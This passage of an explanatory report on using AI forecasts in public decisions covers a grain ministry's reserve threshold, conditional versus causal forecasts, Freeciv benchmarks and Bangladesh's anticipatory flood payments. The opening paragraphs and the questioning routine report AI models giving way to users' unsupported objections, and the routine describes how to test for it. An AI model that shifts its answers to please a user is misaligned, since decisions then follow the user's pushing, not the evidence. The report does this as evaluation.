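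Measurements show uneven progress towards these aims. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 come from the same company and presumably had the same constitution, yet one adopted users' unsupported answers almost four times as often as the other. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-OSS-120B was coherent and GPT-5.6 Sol was steady in Yang's experiment, although Sol's estimates still shifted with the country's name in the election task. The standards are also hard to meet together. A model that never gives way to an unsupported objection can meet the rule against sycophancy while ignoring evidence that a calibrated forecaster would use. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier how often the model gives way to unsupported objections and how often it responds to sound evidence, as Shapira and colleagues recommend for any evaluation of sycophancy.

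### A questioning routine

The official should start a new session for each step below, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. She should also repeat each step several times and compare averages, as she does when testing a rationale. At a few dollars per forecast, the whole routine costs a few hundred dollars.

| What she asks or does | What the answer shows |
|---|---|
| Asks for the chance that the strait closes, then for the chance that it stays open | Points missing from 100%, or in excess of it, measure how much the wording matters |
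| Asks about closure by June, then by December | A higher figure for June means that neither date's forecast is reliable |
| Runs the source file with the states' names removed | A large gap suggests that the forecast rests on the system's earlier beliefs more than on the file |
| Objects that the forecast is too high, then, in another session, that it is too low, with no reason either time | Movement in both directions is giving way; a longer defence with no new facts is arguing harder |
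| Asks which new fact would change the forecast most, and to what figure | A specific answer gives her something to watch for and a figure to test |
| Supplies that fact as a hypothetical report | A forecast that stays put is stubborn, and one that moves far from the promised figure shows that the system predicts its own behaviour badly |

The last step guards against choosing a system merely because it never changes its answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) uses a similar design, adding one sentence whose direction the researchers chose in advance and measuring how far the probability moves. The planner should still check disputed facts outside the chat, because a system's own answers are weak evidence that its claims are true.

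Suppose the planner offered no evidence, but the model changed its forecast to 14% when she called it too high and to 30% when she called it too low. At 14%, the average loss without a reserve is 11.2 million, slightly less than the 12 million the reserve costs. At 30%, it is 24 million. Whether the ministry bought the grain would then have depended on which objection she made.

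## From a probability to a decision

The grain ministry should buy the reserve if the forecast is 30%, but not if it is 14%. The probability at which the decision changes depends on the ministry's costs, so officials can work it out before asking an AI system for a forecast.

### The decision threshold

The reserve costs 12 million whether or not the strait closes. Going without it costs 80 million if the strait closes and nothing otherwise, so if *p* is the probability of closure, the average cost is 80*p* million. The two options cost the same when 80*p* = 12, which gives *p* = 15%. In general,

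decision threshold = cost of acting / loss that acting avoids

Acting is cheaper on average when the probability is above the threshold. The system's forecast of 20% is above it, because the reserve costs 12 million and going without it costs an average of 16 million.

If the grain would run out during a long closure, so that the reserve prevented only 60 million of the loss, the threshold would rise to 12/60, or 20%. That equals the system's forecast, so the ministry would have no reason to prefer either option. The threshold also depends on the cost of a false alarm. If the reserve prevented the whole loss and the ministry could resell unused grain for 9 million, a year without a closure would cost it only 3 million, and the threshold would drop to about 4%. Asking a grain dealer about resale prices could therefore affect the decision more than another week of work on the forecast.

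### When accuracy matters

A wrong forecast does no harm if it is on the same side of the 15% threshold as the true probability. If the true probability is 20%, the ministry buys the reserve whether the system gives 16% or 60%. A forecast of 14% would lead it not to buy the reserve, which costs 4 million more on average. For any forecast on the wrong side, the average extra cost is 80 million multiplied by the gap between the true probability and 15%.

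Further research is therefore most valuable when the forecast is close to the threshold. Suppose officials think the forecast is equally likely to be 10 percentage points too high or 10 too low, and they would learn which from further research. The table shows average costs in millions.

| Forecast | True probability | Cost of deciding now | Cost of deciding after research | Value of the research |
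|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% or 20% | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 15% | 5% or 25% | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 20% | 10% or 30% | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 25% | 15% or 35% | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Accuracy scores don't measure whether a forecast improves a decision. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which studies how to combine language models' predictions with forecasts from other sources, cautions that the improvements it reports are in accuracy, not in the quality of decisions. Raising the forecast for an event from 50% to its true probability of 70% improves the expected Brier score by 0.04, but the ministry would have bought the reserve at either forecast.

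### Waiting for a warning

So far the ministry has been choosing between buying now and never buying. It could also wait and buy only if insurers withdraw their cover, which they are seven times as likely to do when a closure is coming as when one is not.

With a 20% forecast, the ministry has a 22% chance of seeing a withdrawal (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1). Closure would then be about 64% likely, so it would buy. Without a withdrawal, closure would be about 8% likely, which is below the threshold. The cost of waiting has two parts:

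- In 22% of cases the ministry buys the reserve after a warning, at an average cost of 0.22 × 12 = 2.64 million.
- In 6% of cases (0.2 × 0.3) the strait closes without a warning, at an average cost of 0.06 × 80 = 4.8 million.

The total is about 7.4 million, compared with 12 million for buying now. The forecast is above the threshold, but the ministry still does better by waiting. If the reserve prevented only 60 million of the loss, waiting would cost 10.2 million, while buying now and never buying would each cost 16 million.

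Waiting also makes the exact forecast less important. With these figures, waiting is the cheapest policy for any forecast between about 2.5% and 35%. If the only choices were to buy now or never, the official's 10% forecast of closure and the system's 20% forecast would lead to different decisions, but waiting is cheaper under both. It also remains the cheapest policy when a planner's objections move the forecast between 14% and 30%. The 2.5% to 35% range depends on how reliable the warning is, and the 0.7 and 0.1 used here are guesses that officials should check against past disputes.

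This assumes that the ministry can still get the grain in time and at the same price, although other importers will also want grain once insurers withdraw. If the grain always arrived in time, the price could rise to about 33 million before waiting became worse than buying now. If the price stayed at 12 million, waiting would remain the better choice as long as the grain arrived in time for at least about 59% of the closures that follow a warning. If both problems occurred, with the price doubling and a quarter of the deliveries arriving too late, waiting would cost 12.9 million.

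The ministry could reduce both risks by paying a supplier a fee now to hold the grain for a year at a price of 12 million, with delivery within a set number of days. The contract is worth buying if the fee is below about 4.5 million, the average saving from waiting.

The ministry gains nothing by waiting for information that can't change its decision. For example, if news of a diplomatic visit would move the forecast to either 17% or 25%, the ministry would buy in both cases.

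### Where the threshold rule fails

If a ministry waits, it has a 6% chance of losing 80 million, which buying now would prevent. A ministry that compares only average costs counts that risk as a cost of 4.8 million (6% of 80 million), which makes sense if it can absorb the loss. A poorer ministry should be willing to pay more than 4.8 million to avoid the risk.

A common way to represent this is to judge each outcome by the logarithm of the money left, so that losing half of a small budget counts as much as losing half of a large one. Suppose the ministry has 100 million for emergencies. Buying the reserve leaves 88 million, and a closure without it leaves 20 million. The threshold becomes

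*p* = ln(100/88) / ln(100/20) = 7.9%

which is about half of the original 15%. With a budget of 1,000 million it would be 14.5%, so the simple rule is nearly right for a ministry that could easily afford the loss. For the poorer ministry, waiting is as bad as a certain loss of 11.7 million, which is hardly better than paying 12 million now.

Nobody can put a sensible price on a ruinous loss such as a famine. As the loss in the formula grows, the threshold falls towards zero, and almost any precaution seems justified. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that if preparing too little is always worse than preparing too much, people can defend every extra safety expense by mentioning a catastrophe. Their review, for the research organisation RAND, covers forecasts of when AI will do most economically valuable work as well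 as people, and language models wrote most of the first draft. A ministry with 50 possible catastrophes and money for only five reserves has to rank the dangers, and setting a separate threshold for each one doesn't rank them.

The ministry may also not know how large the loss would be. If it could be anywhere from 40 million to 200 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 30% to 6%, and a 20% forecast isn't enough to decide whether to act. If the two extremes are equally likely and closure is equally probable in both cases, the ministry can use the average loss of 120 million, which gives a threshold of 10%. But finding out more about the loss would be better. Sarma and colleagues note that two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably decide differently, because they have different aims, constraints and tolerance for risk. A more accurate forecast wouldn't remove those differences.

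### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast gives the probability of closure if something happens, such as the government sending warships to escort the grain ships. Readers can easily mistake this probability for a measure of the escorts' effect. Governments tend to send escorts when the danger has already risen, so closures can follow escorts without being caused by them. The figures below are invented, but they fit the ministry's overall forecast of 20%.

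| Situation | Chance of this situation | Chance of escorts | Closure with escorts | Closure without escorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 30% | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| Calm | 70% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Escorts lower the strait's risk of closure by a third when the situation is tense and make no difference when it is calm. But the strait closes in 40% of all cases with escorts and 11% of those without, so someone who read these conditional forecasts as effects would wrongly conclude that escorts more than triple the risk. If the government always sent escorts, the chance of closure would be 18.5% (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5%), compared with 26% if it never did.

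The right pair of numbers for the ministry depends on who decides whether to send escorts. If the navy decides and the ministry only watches, the escorts are a warning sign, and 40% is the right forecast for buying grain. If ministers decide, they need the 18.5% and the 26%. Statisticians write the first kind of probability as P(closure | escorts) and the second as P(closure | do(escorts)). The plain 20% was enough for the reserve decision because storing grain presumably doesn't affect whether the strait closes.

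Astral Codex Ten describes a way to get from conditional forecasts to causal ones. The forecaster estimates the probability of every combination of the relevant variables, then compares cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask people to estimate but takes little effort with AI. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

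The method works only if the list includes everything that affects both the action and the outcome. Someone who left tension off the list would still conclude that escorts are dangerous. Adding variables can also make the comparison misleading. If escorts work by persuading insurers to keep their cover, a comparison limited to cases where insurers kept it would hide most of the benefit.

### How well AI answers "what if" questions

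When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers told Astral Codex Ten that the models did not seem to fully understand the concept. They expected gradual improvement, but in 2026 they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters on such questions. They were also preparing a benchmark to measure the gap.

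Conditional questions link several events, and Andrews and Sarkar found that language models' probabilities become less coherent as the logical relationships between events get richer. Models also have trouble keeping to an assumption. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) cites earlier work in which models asked to assume something false often reverted to the facts they had learned. It adds that an answer about a hypothetical world can sound plausible while departing from the premise, skipping steps or reversing cause and effect.

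Causal forecasts are harder to test, because we can observe what happened with the escorts or without them, but not both. Researchers can observe both in a computer game by loading a saved game, changing one thing and playing on. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations trade, expand and fight. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and answer questions about later turns.

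In two small trials, the researchers gave a civilisation 500 gold or changed its government to a republic. All nine models' forecasts were, on average, closer to what happened when the models were told of the change. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score stayed at about 0.17. With the real change of government, its score was 0.36, which is worse than answering 50% every time. This suggests that the model reacted to the content of the change, not just to the word "if", but the worse score is hard to reconcile with the gains in the main trials. Lee and colleagues call the trials demonstrations, not a full test.

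A much larger test, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), followed in October 2026. It tested eleven models on forecasts at up to 1,900 points in 475 Freeciv worlds, though Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol forecast at only 190 of those points to limit the cost. For the causal questions, the researchers changed something in the game, such as a treasury, a city or one civilisation's attitude to another, and compared the result with the same game left alone. They also made placebo changes, which had almost no effect on the game.

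In the main setting, ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but none predicted their size well. On the measure of size, where a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast of no effect scores 0, every model scored below 0. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60, which means its errors added up to 1.6 times the size of the effects. Chance events in the game can't explain the negative scores, because a model could have scored 0 by always predicting no effect.

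The models mostly overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much after a placebo as after a real change. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. It scored +0.13 on size and reacted far less to placebos, but nobody has such a manual for disputes between coastal states.

Models that were good at ordinary forecasts weren't always good at causal ones. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at predicting quantities such as population, but seven others were better at predicting the direction of effects. In a separate experiment, four models advised an AI player on its plans. Kimi K3 had the highest scores on ordinary forecasts, but the player seemed to do slightly worse with Kimi K3's advice than when it reviewed its own plan. It seemed to do better with advice from Opus or Sol. With only four advisers, this is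 weak evidence that causal skill is what makes advice useful.

One of the researchers' examples also shows how hard it is to judge advice. Sol recommended a tax rise to pay for defences, the attack never came, and the player lost research time. The researchers present the tax rise as a costly precaution. They may well be right, but judging advice only by what happened afterwards would also make a grain reserve look like a mistake in every year the strait stayed open.

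These were games with computer players that follow fixed rules, so the numbers don't transfer to real governments. Still, a ministry has good reason not to rely on a system's estimate of how much an action will help. Suppose escorts cost 5 million and the system estimates that they cut the chance of closure by 10 points. Without a reserve, that would save 8 million on average, so the escorts would be worth sending. If the true effect is half as large, they would save only 4 million, which is less than they cost. The ministry can also run its own placebo test by asking the system for the chance of closure if the navy repaints its patrol boats. If that moves the forecast by 4 points, an estimated effect of 5 points for the escorts is very little evidence that they would help.

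### What planners lack

Telling the Future argues that decision-makers need to know the reasons for a forecast and what would change it, and that they also need to explore many alternatives. Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because the forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. They give the example of a 20% forecast, from which a planner can learn little about whether any particular action would change the probability. These views come from people who produce or study forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence of what planners want.

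The RAND review recommends asking conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change under different investments or diplomatic policies. This is sensible advice, but AI systems have their weakest record on this kind of question. Planners should at least specify whether they want to know what usually accompanies a policy or what the policy would cause.

The review also recommends concrete triggers, meaning observable events that prompt planners to reconsider, but it warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy. The reviewers think this is partly because people can't easily specify a threshold in advance or agree on its significance once AI passes it. They conclude that planners should use indicators to structure a continuing assessment, without committing anyone to a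 particular response.

This allows delay, which can be harmful when the ministry has only a few days' warning. Automatic responses can work when officials can measure the danger and have agreed on what to do.

### Paying for a flood before it arrives

In June 2020, the United Nations approved a plan to help people along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh before the next severe flood. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020) sets out the plan, which had two triggers. The first was a ten-day forecast of more than a 50% chance that the river's flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second, which happens about once in five years. This would release money for preparations. The second was a five-day forecast that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. This would start the payments.

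The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund had set aside $5.34 million. Most of it was for cash payments of about $53 each to poor households, and the rest would pay for things like animal feed, flood-proof storage and health supplies. Each agency knew in advance what it would do and how much it would get.

The plan also reported false alarms. In a test on past data, both triggers were met in 40% of cases, only the first in 30%, and only the second in 30%. At those rates, three in seven early alerts would have led to no payments, and three in seven floods that led to payments would have come without an early alert.

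The first trigger came within days, when a forecast on 4 July led the UN to release $5.2 million immediately, according to the World Food Programme's *UN helps monsoon-affected river communities in Bangladesh before peak flooding hits*. The flood that followed was one of the most severe on record. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* reports that the cash reached about 145,000 people, 100 days earlier than in the response to the 2019 flood. At four or five people per household, that is roughly half of the 61,500 households in the plan.

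Recipients seem to have benefited. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021) found that households that got the cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating than households that did not. Recipients were also more likely to evacuate themselves and their livestock. The flood came so quickly that administrative problems kept some households from being paid, and the study used those households as its comparison group. Because the cash was not assigned at random, the comparison could mislead if the unpaid households differed from recipients in other ways.

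The published findings are a little more mixed. A supplementary table to *The Importance of Being Early?* (2026) compares households in the same locality. Recipients had better-fed children, higher life satisfaction and smaller asset losses, but the effects on adults' food and on borrowing were not statistically significant.

The evaluation covers only one year, in which the flood came, so it can't show whether the policy pays for itself after counting false alarms. That depends on how often they happen and how much they cost. They probably cost less here than for most precautions, since $53 still helps a poor family in a year without a flood. If the ministry could resell its grain, its false alarms would also cost less, which would lower its threshold for acting.

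The triggers also held back money when the danger was lower. According to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?*, conditions didn't reach the thresholds in 2021 or 2022, so the fund released nothing. Conditions reached the thresholds in July 2024, and PreventionWeb reports that the fund allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes of the alert.

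The ministry can copy the method more easily than the trigger. A river has a gauge and decades of measurements, and its level doesn't depend on what the trigger is. Insurers' notices are nearly as easy to observe, but the ministry has few past closures from which to learn how often the notices give warning. A coastal state that learned of the ministry's trigger could also time its blockade to avoid setting it off.

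### Forecasts that change what they predict

Governments, insurers and grain dealers react to forecasts, whereas a river does not. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target that companies felt they had to meet. Similarly, a forecast of closure could help cause the closure if insurers read it and withdrew their cover. It could also help prevent the closure if it alarmed the coastal states into reaching an agreement.

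This is a weak objection to using forecasts for the reserve. The ministry can keep the forecast private, and buying grain quietly should have little effect on the strait. The danger is greater if many importers use the same system. If they all get a forecast of 20% and buy in the same week, the price of the reserve might rise from 12 million to 18 million, which would raise the threshold to 22.5%.

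A published forecast can still be right if the forecaster allows for the reaction to it. Suppose the chance of closure is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that chance by half a point because the coastal states negotiate harder. Publishing 30% would lower the chance to 15%, making the forecast wrong, but publishing 20% would lower it to 20%, which matches the forecast. But the forecaster has to know how strong the reaction will be, and the Freeciv tests suggest that AI systems are poor at estimating the size of effects.

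Scoring the forecasts is a harder problem because governments act on them. If governments respond to 100 forecasts of 20% by halving each risk, about ten of the events will happen instead of 20, and a useful system will seem to exaggerate. The system could instead forecast the chance of closure if nobody intervenes, and the ministry could score only the cases without intervention. However, governments will have intervened in the cases that worried them most, so the remaining cases will be safer than average and the system may still look too pessimistic.

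### The ministry's forecast in full

A planner can act on a forecast more easily if it states the decision it is meant to inform. The table shows what the ministry's file might contain, using the figures from the invented case. The AI system can draft the entries about the strait, but the ministry has to supply the costs, the threshold and the name of the person who will act.

| Field | The ministry's entry |
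|---|---|
| Question | Will the strait close within a year? It counts as closed if the port authority's log shows no grain ship passing for thirty days in a row. |
| Forecast | 20%, with the date and the version of the system. An official's own estimate, written first, was 10%. |
| Reasons | Comparable straits closed in 6 of 150 recorded years (4%). The dispute over fishing rights and other current evidence multiply the odds by six. |
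| Firmness | Weak. There is no scored record for this strait, and the right figure could be 12% or 30%. |
| Options | Buy the reserve now, never buy it, or buy it after a warning. |
| Stakes | The reserve costs 12 million and prevents a loss of 80 million, or 60 million if the closure outlasts the grain. |
| Decision threshold | 15%, or 20% if the reserve prevents only 60 million of the loss. |
| What would change the forecast | If insurers withdraw their cover, closure is 64% likely; if they don't, 8%. |
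| Conditional forecasts | 40% if the navy sends escorts and 11% if it doesn't. These are warning signs and do not measure what escorts achieve. |
| Choice | Wait, and pay a supplier up to 4.5 million to hold the grain at 12 million. If no supplier will guarantee price and delivery, compare the cost of waiting with buying now again. |
| Trigger and action | When the main insurer gives notice that it will cancel its cover, the deputy minister orders the grain the same day. |
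| Review | Every month, and at once if the fishing talks fail or the price of grain rises by a quarter. |
| Scoring | After a year, record whether the strait closed, whether a warning came first, and whether anyone intervened. |
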